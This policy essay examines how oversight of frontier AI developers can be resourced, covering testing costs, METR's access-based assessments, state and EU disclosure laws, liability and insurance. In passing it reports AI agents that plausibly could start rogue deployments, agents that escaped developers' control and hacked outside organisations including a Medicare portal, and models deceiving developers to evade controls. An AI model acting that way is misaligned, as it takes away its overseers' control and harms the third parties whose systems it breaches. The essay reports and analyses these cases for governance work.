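Testing is probably getting more expensive relative to training. AISI estimates that time horizons double every 4.7 months. At that rate, the longest tasks models can do become about six times as long each year. If the tokens needed rise with task length as AISI's power law suggests, each run on the longest tasks would need about 3.5 to 6 times as many tokens each year. The cost of the largest training runs is rising by a factor of 2 to 3.5 a year, depending on which of the two estimates above is right.

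If the price of a token stayed the same, the ratio of testing cost to training cost would therefore stay about level or as much as triple each year. The most expensive case in the table, at 0.24 per cent, would reach 10 per cent in about three and a half years at the fastest rate, and in seven years at 1.7 times a year, which is nearer the middle of the range.

These projections may overstate the increase. Tokens for a given level of ability have been getting cheaper, and newer models solve some tasks with fewer of them. The time horizons AISI measured were rising even with the budget fixed at 2.5 million tokens, so models were completing longer tasks without using more. But cheaper tokens don't reduce the cost of human attempts, which would rise in step with the length of the tasks, about sixfold a year. At that rate, $1 million would become $36 million in two years. Testers would almost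 certainly stop timing people on the longest tasks before then.

AISI's results over the next few years could show whether testing costs have to rise with training costs. It already tests models at several budgets and is trying to find the smallest one at which a model stops solving new tasks. If it ran the same tasks on each new frontier model with 50 million, 500 million and 5 billion tokens, and published the full cost, including staff, regulators could see whether the cost of testing at that smallest budget was rising faster than the cost of training. They would also need developers to report the cost of each final training run, which companies now rarely do.

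AISI is also trying to predict the results of expensive tests from cheaper ones. It could publish a forecast based on each 50-million-token run before starting the longer run, then compare the forecast with the result. If the forecasts proved accurate for several generations of models, testers could reserve billion-token runs for occasional checks. If the forecasts kept underestimating the models, regulators would have to pay for the longer tests or rely on other evidence of the models' capabilities.

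## Whether access and disclosure can make up for a small technical staff

METR had unusually good access to AI companies in 2026, so its work is the best available evidence on how far access can make up for a small staff.

### What a few people learned from the inside

Between 16 February and 16 March 2026, METR assessed whether the AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each company shared its most capable internal model, the model's raw written reasoning, and non-public information about how the company used and monitored AI. METR concluded that the agents plausibly could have started small rogue deployments, but could not have made them highly robust against the companies' countermeasures. A tester with only the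 released models would have missed much of the evidence for these conclusions, however much computing power it had.

In May, METR published a review of part of Anthropic's February risk report, in which the company argued that the risk of its models causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low. METR wrote, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions, and had counted one missing answer as a no. METR also thought that AI could speed up research dangerously before automating it completely. It still agreed that the risk was very low, but based that judgment on other evidence, including its own tests.

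Finding these faults took people who understood surveys and AI research. But according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic's argument relied substantially on non-public evidence, and METR did not consider whether the company was right to leave that evidence out.

In METR's most ambitious assessment, which ran from 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined data on test scores, computing, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, although METR would not have been surprised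 by 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the increase.

Access also let METR compare what Anthropic told the public with what it wrote privately. In August the company said publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that in the private version Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in the private version. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe was low, but found it plausible that the models Anthropic had in mid-July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

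Two and a half people working for 11 weeks is about half a person-year. Even if each cost $1 million a year, the assessment would have cost about $530,000 in staff time, which is roughly Anthropic's revenue for four minutes. But METR could do the work this cheaply only because it already employed people who knew what to ask for. In August 2026 METR announced that it had raised around $71 million in commitments in six months, about seven times CAISSI's yearly allocation, although donors may pay the money over several years. Access makes each assessment cheaper, but the evaluator still needs its threshold capacity.

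### Who controls the findings

METR's terms varied considerably between projects. For the *Frontier Risk Report*, METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company then decided what non-public information METR could publish. Each company received a draft of the public report a week before publication but could not veto it. Until a company approved the use of its information, it could withdraw without a public announcement, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company joined and then withdrew.

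METR acknowledges that the project "was not designed to provide robust accountability". METR depends on good relations with the companies, which made it less willing to contest redactions. It also left out some unflattering claims that it couldn't firmly defend and that mattered little to its conclusions.

METR had less access in other projects. Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) had 10 business days with the model, along with its scores on 212 benchmarks and one interview, and Anthropic could edit the summary. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but removed nothing.

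| METR's project in 2026 | What METR saw | What the company could do |
|---|---|---|
| Internal agents at four companies, February to March | internal models and non-public information | withhold its own information or leave unannounced |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September | the model for 10 business days, benchmark scores, one interview | edit the summary, which METR then signed off |
| Anthropic's report on misalignment, published in October | the internal report only | veto or redact the review |
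| The pace of research at Anthropic, August to October | internal data and about 15 interviews | redact any non-public information |

Anthropic used its right to redact in the last of these, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. The concern is reasonable, since publishing the details might speed up the race that worries METR. But because of the redactions, readers have to trust METR's interpretation of evidence that, by its own account, had several plausible interpretations.

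Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks outsiders should have to trust an evaluator's honesty but not its judgement on hard scientific questions. Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of OpenAI's July hacking incident, adds that published evidence makes it easier to tell a rigorous evaluator from an overly friendly one. When some of the evidence is redacted, a public regulator could partly make up for this by reading the unredacted version in confidence, as bank examiners do. METR can also read confidential material, but it can't order a company to act on what it finds.

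The terms have since improved. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR staff would have access similar to that of its employees. Six of them now work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto their findings and can require redactions only in categories set in advance, but it decides what belongs in each category.

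More money is coming too, most of it from industry. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Together that is about $400 million a year, or 40 times CAISI's allocation. Anthropic concedes that there are no standards yet for what such evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them. METR relies on donations, which avoids some of the conflicts of interest that industry funding creates, but its independence still needs protection. Anthropic offered a job to a member of the October assessment team, who declined, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

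### What the law compels

The European Union has the strongest powers, in force since 2 August 2026. The AI Office can demand documents and access to models. It can also run its own evaluation if the documents are not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate a serious risk across the EU, particularly after a warning from its scientific panel. A developer that refuses access to its model faces the same maximum fine as one that breaks the AI Act's other rules for general-purpose models.

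These powers may not cover everything that happens inside a company, because the Act does not apply to research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. In October, The Next Web reported that some lawyers thought this exemption covered the tests in which OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents had escaped and hacked other organisations (*EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*). The Commission may soon test that reading, as it plans to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as this month, according to a December 2026 Reuters account of a Bloomberg report.

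California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, mostly requires disclosure. Large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, report on new models when they release them, and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The law doesn't let the state test models or inspect a company's systems. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also requires published safety plans and creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

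The federal government has less formal power, but in June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July. An executive order that month called for a "voluntary framework" giving the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. Lawfare's October 2026 article *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* describes the result as licensing in practice. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information on the framework, so outsiders can't tell what access it provides.

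| Rules | What developers provide | Deadline for reporting a serious incident | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | documents, information and model access on demand | without undue delay | 3 per cent of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53 | published safety plan, summaries of internal risks | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | $1 million per violation |
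| New York's RAISE Act | published safety plan | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| US voluntary framework | early access to models | none published | none published |

Anthropic earns $1 million in about eight minutes. By the deterrence formula given earlier, a fine of that size would deter only violations that save the company very little, such as filing a form late. Companies may still comply to avoid bad publicity, or because each further violation brings another fine.

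Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). He outlined legislation that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the leading companies, and would let the government block risky training. According to Axios' December 2026 article *AI leaders beg*, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that serves the firms it is supposed to control. Companies that already host evaluators would find such a law easier to obey than their rivals would, but they would lose the freedom to choose the terms.

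### Access that a company can withdraw

Anthropic used that freedom during the October assessment. METR had planned to check how the company divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped the check midway through, before METR reached any conclusion. The company may have had a good reason, but nobody outside it can verify the division now, and a larger METR team could not have verified it either.

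Under a voluntary agreement, a company can cooperate most where it has least to hide. METR noted that criticising redactions could affect its future access. The EU can demand documents, which removes this threat if the AI Office knows what to ask for. METR says it already gives the office technical assistance, which can provide some of that knowledge.

Access also creates a risk for companies. Earlier in 2026, attackers stole a key that METR used for public models. They later probed its public systems, although METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. A company that lets in several small evaluators has to trust the security of each one. An evaluator's security costs therefore depend partly on how much others would pay for the secrets it holds, and that amount rises as the models become more valuable.

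### Reports that come late or never

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a portal for data from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not learn of the breach until September, according to Information Age's November 2026 article *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable". By 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, as Fortune reported that month in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. The public therefore learned of some of these cases months after they happened.

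A short reporting deadline would have helped only once OpenAI knew of the breach, and only if it covered that kind of event. SB 53 mainly covers incidents involving death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, or a model that deceives its developer to get around controls. A break-in with minor effects probably wouldn't qualify, and a report to California's emergency services office might not have reached Canberra. The state could easily write a broader definition, but it would need staff to read the extra reports. If every unauthorised login counted, a small office could receive thousands of reports a year and miss the important one, as the SEC did with Madoff.

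Employees of the regulated firms can sometimes help make up for a small technical staff, at some risk to themselves. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak says the company objected to how Korbak had communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was part of the job. The Associated Press reported both accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*.

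Without the evidence from OpenAI's investigation, outsiders can't tell which account is right. Companies need rules on confidential information, but the three researchers said they feared that messages about the dismissals had already discouraged open disagreement on safety. If staff think that speaking to an evaluator could get them fired, they will say less in interviews, and METR's October assessment relied on about fifteen of them. SB 53 protects certain employees who report concerns about catastrophic risk to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or responsible people within the company, but it doesn't list outside evaluators.

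Government testers can have access and still leave the public uninformed. In August, Congress began asking why CAISSI had stopped publishing its findings on the safety of particular models. Two former officials told the Associated Press, in an article ABC News published in November, that officials at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear the White House could soften or suppress findings to suit the industry. Others think closer ties could bring the centre more prominence and money. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre.

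CAISSI may still be testing models and passing useful results to the companies or to other parts of the government. But private findings don't warn customers, and researchers can't correct a mistake in a test they haven't seen. A larger budget would not fix this, but Congress could require the centre to publish a summary of each evaluation within a fixed time and explain any delay.

### Access without enough skill

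Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, said in October that reviewers need expertise suited to the system, as well as access, for an evaluation to be credible, according to EconoTimes. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) learned this with the Boeing 737 MAX, which it certified in 2017. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a flight-control program called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single sensor wrongly indicated that the nose was too high.

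The FAA had the legal right to see Boeing's designs and test results. It also let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on its behalf, as US law allows. About 45 FAA staff oversaw roughly 1,500 Boeing employees doing this work, according to the Joint Authorities Technical Review (2019), a panel with members from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities. The panel found that information about MCAS had reached the FAA in fragments, through separate groups, so the agency never properly understood the system. It thought that if FAA engineers had known all the details, they would probably have demanded a special review, which would probably have exposed the danger.

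During development, Boeing increased how far MCAS could move the aircraft's horizontal tail at a time, from 0.6 degrees to 2.5. The Seattle Times reported in 2019 that the safety analysis Boeing sent the FAA still gave the lower figure. An engineer with both the analysis and the flight-test results could have noticed the difference in minutes, but someone had to know that the figure mattered and compare the two. To catch the discrepancy, the FAA needed a few engineers who understood the whole system and had enough time to follow it through, rather than 1,500 engineers.

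More skill at the FAA would not have solved every problem. Boeing admitted in 2021 that two of its technical pilots had deceived the agency about MCAS. According to the House transportation committee's 2020 report on the 737 MAX, the FAA's own analysts estimated after the first crash that the uncorrected aircraft could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime, yet the agency let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on a repair.

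The arrangement with Boeing's employees is also relevant to AI evaluators who work inside companies. In a 2016 Boeing survey that the House committee obtained, 39 per cent of respondents doing the FAA's work reported "undue pressure". An evaluator employed by METR is better protected from such pressure than someone on Boeing's payroll, but an evaluator whose firm hopes to sell the developer other services may not be.

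### Testing small teams with planted faults

METR's projects don't show how many problems its small teams missed, because nobody has a complete list of the problems at any company. Researchers could measure this by planting faults. A developer would give evaluators internal records and a test model with known defects, such as an incident missing from a report, a wrong figure in a safety analysis, or worse behavior in one kind of task. The OpenAI cases would be a good source of realistic faults. The study would compare teams of two with full access, teams of eight with full access, and teams of eight with access only to the model.

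If access can replace staff, pairs with full access should find more faults than large teams without it. If large teams with full access then find many more than the pairs, staff size still matters. Detecting the difference between finding 40 per cent of faults and finding 60 per cent would take about 97 faults per group, or ten teams looking for ten faults each. A team that finds one fault is more likely to find others, so the researchers would probably need more teams. Three weeks of work by 30 teams would come to 540 person-weeks and cost about $2.5 million at the FTC's average cost per position, or $10.4 million if each expert cost $1 million a year.

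Planted faults can't show whether a company would cooperate when it had something to hide. To find out, the AI Office could log every request it makes, how long the developer takes to answer, and which later incidents the answers should have revealed. Comparing that log with records from METR's voluntary projects would show whether legal powers produce earlier and fuller answers. Anthropic could also let METR publish the evidence redacted in October once that evidence is too old to help competitors, perhaps after a year. Other researchers could then see whether they would have reached the same conclusion.

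## Whether liability and insurance can pay for oversight of frontier AI

METR relied on donors to fund its reviews of AI developers and on the developers for permission to conduct them. Liability could in principle supply both the money and the access. A developer that expects to pay damages has a reason to spend money on safety. If it buys liability insurance, the insurer takes on part of the risk and so has a reason to check how careful the developer is. The insurer can demand access as a condition of cover, and no legislature has to vote for a budget.

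As a rough illustration, suppose an insurer promises to pay up to $16 billion if a developer's models cause a disaster, and puts the chance at 1 per cent a year. Its expected loss is $160 million a year. If inspections cut the chance by a tenth, they would save the insurer $16 million a year, so it could sensibly spend up to that much on inspecting one developer. By comparison, Congress gives CAISSI $10 million to cover the whole industry. But if the disaster would cost $1 trillion, the same reduction in risk is worth $1 billion a year to the public, and the insurer has no financial reason to spend anything close to that.

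### Shavell's criteria

*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) identifies four considerations that determine whether liability or regulation controls a risk better. One is knowledge, which favours liability when the firm understands the danger and the cost of reducing it better than the state does, because liability leaves the choice of precautions to the firm. Another is administrative cost, which also tends to favour liability, because courts act only after someone is harmed, while inspectors have to visit safe firms too. The other two are the chance that the firm can't pay for all the harm and the chance that nobody sues it, and both favour regulation.

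Developers of frontier AI know more about their models than any agency does, which favours liability. But they may be unable to pay for a catastrophe, and victims may be unable to trace the harm to them, which favours regulation. Shavell's criteria therefore don't support the common argument that liability must be the better tool because regulators lack expertise. In Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1984), where the regulator knows too little about the risk and the firm faces too weak a threat of damages, society generally does best by using both tools.

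### A developer that can't pay

In the earlier deterrence example, a firm could save $100 million by skipping a safety measure. Suppose that skipping it creates a 1 per cent chance of an accident and that the firm has assets of $20 billion. To prevent the accident, the firm will spend up to 1 per cent of what it could lose, and it can't lose more than it owns. The table assumes that every victim sues and wins.

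| Harm from the accident | What prevention is worth to the public | What the firm would spend | Deterrence lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $100 million | $100 million | none |
| $50 billion | $500 million | $200 million | 60% |
| $1 trillion | $10 billion | $200 million | 98% |

If the accident could cost $50 billion, the firm would still take the $100 million measure but would refuse one that cost $300 million, even though the public would gain $200 million on balance. If victims had only an even chance of tracing the accident to the firm, the most it would spend in the last two rows would fall to $100 million. A start-up with $1 billion in assets would spend at most $10 million in any row, so it would never take the measure.

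Compulsory insurance can restore some of the lost deterrence. If the law required a $16 billion policy on top of the firm's own assets, and the insurer lowered the premium for firms that took precautions, the firm would spend up to $360 million on precautions, still 96 per cent too little for a $1 trillion accident. If the insurer couldn't tell whether the firm had taken precautions, it would charge the same premium either way. A $10 billion accident would then cost the firm nothing beyond the premium, so the firm would have no financial reason to prevent one. Compulsory insurance can therefore weaken deterrence if insurers don't inspect the firms they cover.

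The largest developers can pay a lot. Anthropic agreed to a $1.5 billion copyright settlement, about eight days of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026. *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that its insurance did not fully cover the settlement. Liability should therefore work on large developers for ordinary harm and even quite serious accidents.

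### Weil, Trout, Hadfield and Clark

Weil's proposal starts from the last row of the table. *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* argues that most of the expected harm from AI comes from catastrophes after which compensation would not be feasible. The punitive damages for near misses described earlier would collect some of that compensation in advance. In the drug-trial example, each participant would receive $20 million for $100,000 of harm. But the US Supreme Court wrote in 2003 that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. At nine times, each participant would receive $900,000, or 4.5 per cent of what Weil's calculation requires.

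The award also depends directly on the jury's estimate of the chance of catastrophe, which is extremely uncertain. A jury that put it at 0.02 per cent instead of 0.2 per cent would award $2 million. And a developer might prevent the near misses without preventing the catastrophe, for example by training a model not to deceive trial volunteers while leaving it just as likely to do something far worse. In the discussion under *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil accepted that this could happen. Weil suggested giving the most weight to near misses whose prevention would also reduce the larger risk, but that would require another difficult estimate from the jury.

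In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, Cristian Trout (2024) relies more on insurers. Trout would make the developer alone liable, up to a fixed limit, for the worst AI incidents, even if it had not been careless, and would require it to insure against them. An insurer can at least begin to set a price when only one party is liable and the maximum is known. Trout expects insurers to model the risks, monitor developers, advise them on safety and lobby for stricter rules, but regards insurance as an addition to regulation.

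Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, designed a system of licensed private regulators. The government would set a target, such as a maximum accident rate, and the regulators would compete to find the cheapest way of meeting it. A regulator whose clients missed the target would lose its licence.

The government can judge private regulators on results when harms are frequent, such as leaks of personal data, but this hardly works for catastrophes. Suppose the government will tolerate a 0.1 per cent yearly chance of disaster, and one private regulator is so lax that its clients run a 1 per cent yearly chance. That regulator still has a 90 per cent chance of a clean record after ten years, compared with 99 per cent for one that meets the target. The government would have to examine the regulators' methods instead, which takes the same expertise it hoped to get from them.

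State legislators proposed both ideas in 2025. A Rhode Island bill would have made developers strictly liable for certain injuries to people who weren't using the AI system. California's SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, would have let private bodies certify developers, who could then use the certificate as a defence in injury lawsuits. Neither bill became law that year. The California approach gives up some liability in exchange for private oversight, so a lax certifier would weaken both liability and oversight.

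### What insurers sell in 2026

Many insurers have responded to AI by excluding it from their policies. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for much of the American industry, introduced optional forms that let insurers remove generative AI from general liability cover. Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* reports that insurers had asked for such tools. The law firm Jones Day expects many insurers to adopt the forms (*AEye on Coverage*, 2026). The insurer Berkley went further with an "absolute" exclusion for policies that protect directors and professionals. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) reports that this exclusion applies to both using and developing AI.

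Older cyberattack or property policies may still cover some losses. Carrier Management (2026) quotes a specialist who thinks some insurers will charge extra for AI risks instead of excluding them. Customers can also push back on exclusions when they renew.

A few companies sell insurance designed for AI. One is AIUC, a start-up that combines a safety standard, an independent audit and liability insurance, with lower prices for safer systems (Fortune, 2025). Its auditors try to make an AI agent leak data, invent facts or act dangerously. The voice company ElevenLabs passed tests involving more than 5,000 simulated attacks to qualify for a policy, according to Coverager's *ElevenLabs secures AI agent insurance*. The inspection firm LRQA says that certified companies face thousands of such tests every quarter.

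Supporters of insurance hope for this arrangement, but on a larger scale and for a different kind of harm. A typical claim might involve an assistant that misquotes a tax rule or reveals a customer's address. Such failures are common enough for an insurer to learn what they cost. The inspections would reveal little about whether a frontier model could escape its developer's control.

Anthropic warned in its filing for its stock-market listing in October 2026 that the whole insurance industry may lack the capacity or expertise to cover a severe AI incident, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). Companies have reason to list every conceivable risk in such filings, because shareholders can sue over omissions. For the argument that liability and insurance can pay for oversight, a lack of expertise is a more serious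 problem than a lack of capacity, because a pool of insurers or a government can add money, but an insurer that doesn't understand the risk can't inspect for it.

### Boilers and reactors

In 1865 boilers on the steamboat *Sultana* exploded and killed more than 1,100 people. The next year businessmen in Hartford, Connecticut, founded a company that insured steam boilers. Its engineers inspected the boilers and wrote design standards. Most American states now require boiler inspections and accept those done by insurers' qualified inspectors, so private staff do much of the work that public staff would otherwise do.

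The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company didn't make boilers safe by itself. American boilers still exploded about once a day between 1895 and 1905, three decades after the company began, and owners could decline to buy insurance. Massachusetts adopted compulsory boiler rules after an explosion at a shoe factory in Brockton killed 58 people in 1905. Other states followed, and explosions eventually became rare. Boilers were also unusually easy to insure, because there were thousands of similar ones, they failed often, and an engineer could see the corrosion.

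Nuclear power is a closer comparison to frontier AI because its worst accidents are rare and enormous. In 1957 private insurers would cover a plant for at most $60 million. The Price-Anderson Act capped operators' liability and provided up to $500 million of public money on top of the insurance. Congress later replaced the public money with an industry pool. Each site now carries $500 million of private insurance, and if an accident's damages exceeded that, every operator would contribute up to about $166 million per reactor, for a total of roughly $16 billion. Operators owe nothing beyond that, although Congress could pay more.

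The insurers paid about $71 million after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, and the industry has never had to call on the pool. Because one operator's accident would hurt all the others, the operators founded an institute that year to inspect each other's plants. Emergency shutdowns became much less common over the following decade, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission also tightened its rules after the accident, so it is hard to say how much the inspections contributed.

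The American cap on nuclear liability would be far too low for a disaster on the scale of Fukushima, where the operator has paid more than ¥10 trillion in compensation, roughly four times the cap, and needed government support to do it. Insurance also never replaced public inspection of American reactors. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission spends just under $1 billion a year, most of it from fees on the companies it licenses. That is about $10 million for each operating reactor, as much as CAISI receives for all of frontier AI, although part of the commission's money goes to other work.

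Five leading AI developers could build a $16 billion pool by promising $3.2 billion each, which is about 17 days of Anthropic's revenue. Agreeing on when to pay could be harder. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) predicts disputes over what counts as an insurable AI incident, whereas a release of radiation is easy to recognise. Members would also have to show their rivals how they work, and joint safety rules could bring antitrust claims. In September 2026 subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google over an alleged agreement to slow AI development (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). Congress could exempt a pool from such claims.

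The law professors Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz argue in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* that insurers usually do much less to prevent losses than the boiler example suggests. An insurer that pays for safety research can't easily stop its competitors from using the results. A demanding insurer, like a strict private verifier, may lose customers to more lenient competitors. And an insurer can often make money from a risky customer by charging more. Cyber insurance fits this account. For years many insurers relied on questionnaires about customers' security, and they widely required basic precautions such as a second login step only after ransomware claims rose sharply around 2020.

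Compulsory cover and a single pool would address some of these objections, since developers couldn't leave and the pool would keep the benefit of its own research. But the cyber insurers learned from many claims, whereas AI insurers would have few or none for the largest risks and would have to depend on the same evaluators, whose methods are still immature.

### Lawsuits that ask for orders

Private plaintiffs have begun asking courts to control AI developers directly. On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. They want a judge to use California's Unfair Competition Law to stop development of the most advanced models. The practices they call unlawful include building AI that improves itself and deploying systems that can hack other people's computers or escape their developers' control, according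 to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026). No court had ruled by the day after the filing.

To sue under this law, the nonprofits have to show that the companies caused them a loss. They say they had to divert resources from other work (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). The California Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023. It will be harder to persuade a judge to halt an industry because of harm that mostly hasn't happened.

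The suit does show how disclosure can help plaintiffs with little money. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) quotes Anthropic's warning about insurers from a version of the company's securities filing dated two days before the complaint. Securities law had required Anthropic to describe its risks to investors, and the nonprofits used that description at no cost.

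The nonprofits are asking for a court order, not damages, so the case wouldn't create a fund for victims or inspectors. An order does work against a firm that couldn't pay for the harm. But if the judge allowed development to resume under conditions, the court would need either the technical staff that the regulator lacks or experts appointed at the companies' expense to decide whether the companies met them.

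States have more money for such cases. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026 over harm to children, and in September asked the judge to bar the company from developing new models without outside oversight. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that OpenAI then said it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards. The judge had not ruled on the request, and OpenAI may have paused for other reasons, since it had been dealing with hacking incidents involving its agents for two months. Eight more states sued OpenAI in October.

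### Who pays the auditor

Insurance, licensing and voluntary evaluation all depend on someone reporting honestly about a company that may be paying them. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested a remedy in Gujarat and published the results in 2013 as *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*. The state required polluting factories to hire private auditors to measure their emissions, and let each factory choose and pay its own. The economists randomly split 473 factories into two groups. One group kept this system. For the other, they assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and had a second team repeat a sample of the measurements. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate readings.

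Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of factories exceeded the limit for particulate matter, but the repeat measurements found that 59 per cent did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were 80 per cent less likely to report a factory falsely as compliant. The factories they audited also cut pollution. The worst polluters, which were most at risk of action by the regulator, made the largest cuts. The state later adopted random assignment for its audits.

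The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show whether the central pool, the random assignment or the repeat measurements mattered most. It does suggest that an AI developer shouldn't choose and pay its own evaluator without any outside check. A levy of 0.13 per cent on Anthropic's revenue alone would raise as much as UK AISI's budget. A public body could collect such a levy, pay evaluators from it and decide who examines which developer.

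Parts of the Gujarat design would be difficult to copy. Gujarat had enough auditors to assign them by lottery, but few organisations can evaluate a frontier model. A second team can check an auditor's reading by measuring a chimney's emissions again, but it is harder to tell whether an evaluator was wrong to call a risk "very low". Repeat checks would work best for parts of an evaluation that have a definite answer, such as whether a model completed a hacking task or whether a report left out a known incident.

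### Testing insurers and auditors

Researchers could repeat the Gujarat trial with companies that sell AI agents to businesses, since there are many more of them than frontier developers. They would give each auditor a system with a known serious fault. Half the auditors would work for the company that built the system, which could decide whether to hire them again the next year. The rest would be assigned to companies and paid from a central pool. The trial would need about 60 audits in each group to detect a drop in wrongly passed systems from 30 to 10 per cent. If both groups passed about the same share of faulty systems, the auditors' skill would matter more than who pays them, and a levy would not solve the main problem.

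A state could test insurers separately by asking several of them to quote for a $1 billion policy on the same fictitious developer. Some would receive a file describing strong safeguards, and others a file with a serious weakness, such as a monitoring system that staff often switch off. If the quotes hardly differed, or every insurer refused to quote, requiring insurance would not make developers safer. If insurers asked for access and charged much more when the file showed the weakness, the state could make cover compulsory and track how much of the premiums insurers spent on inspections.

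## Which functions need resources on the firms' scale

Premiums, levies and fees can all move money from AI developers to the people who check them, but they don't determine how much money the checkers need. One answer, between matching the firms' budgets and relying on legal powers alone, is that a regulator needs a minimum capacity for each regulatory function.

The Institute for Progress (IFP) has made the most detailed estimate of what the US government's testing centre needs. It listed the tasks that the Trump administration's AI Action Plan gives the centre, estimated the staff each would take, and arrived at $84 million a year. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* uses a similar method for a larger centre. Some people who are wary of regulation also support more funding. *Keep the Mission, Expand the Resources* (2026),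 published in the free-market Manhattan Institute's magazine, City Journal, argues that the centre has the right focus but needs more capacity. None of the three asks for a budget on the developers' scale.

### Three tests for each function

Three questions help to decide whether threshold capacity is enough for a given function:

- Does its cost rise with the firm's spending?
- Can the law move the cost to the firm?
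- Can the firm raise the regulator's cost at will?

A fixed public budget is enough for an oversight function if its cost doesn't rise with the firm's spending and the firm can't inflate it. If the cost does rise but the law can make the firm pay it, total spending on oversight has to grow, but the public budget can stay small. A regulator needs public money on the firm's scale only when the cost rises and the law can't make the firm pay it.

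Writing rules clearly doesn't require resources on the firms' scale, since one rule on reporting incidents covers a developer with $1 billion in revenue as well as one with $68 billion. Firms can add to the work by sending long objections and suing, and regulators have to revise rules more often when the technology changes quickly. Letting firms draft the rules would save public money but give them influence over what the rules require.

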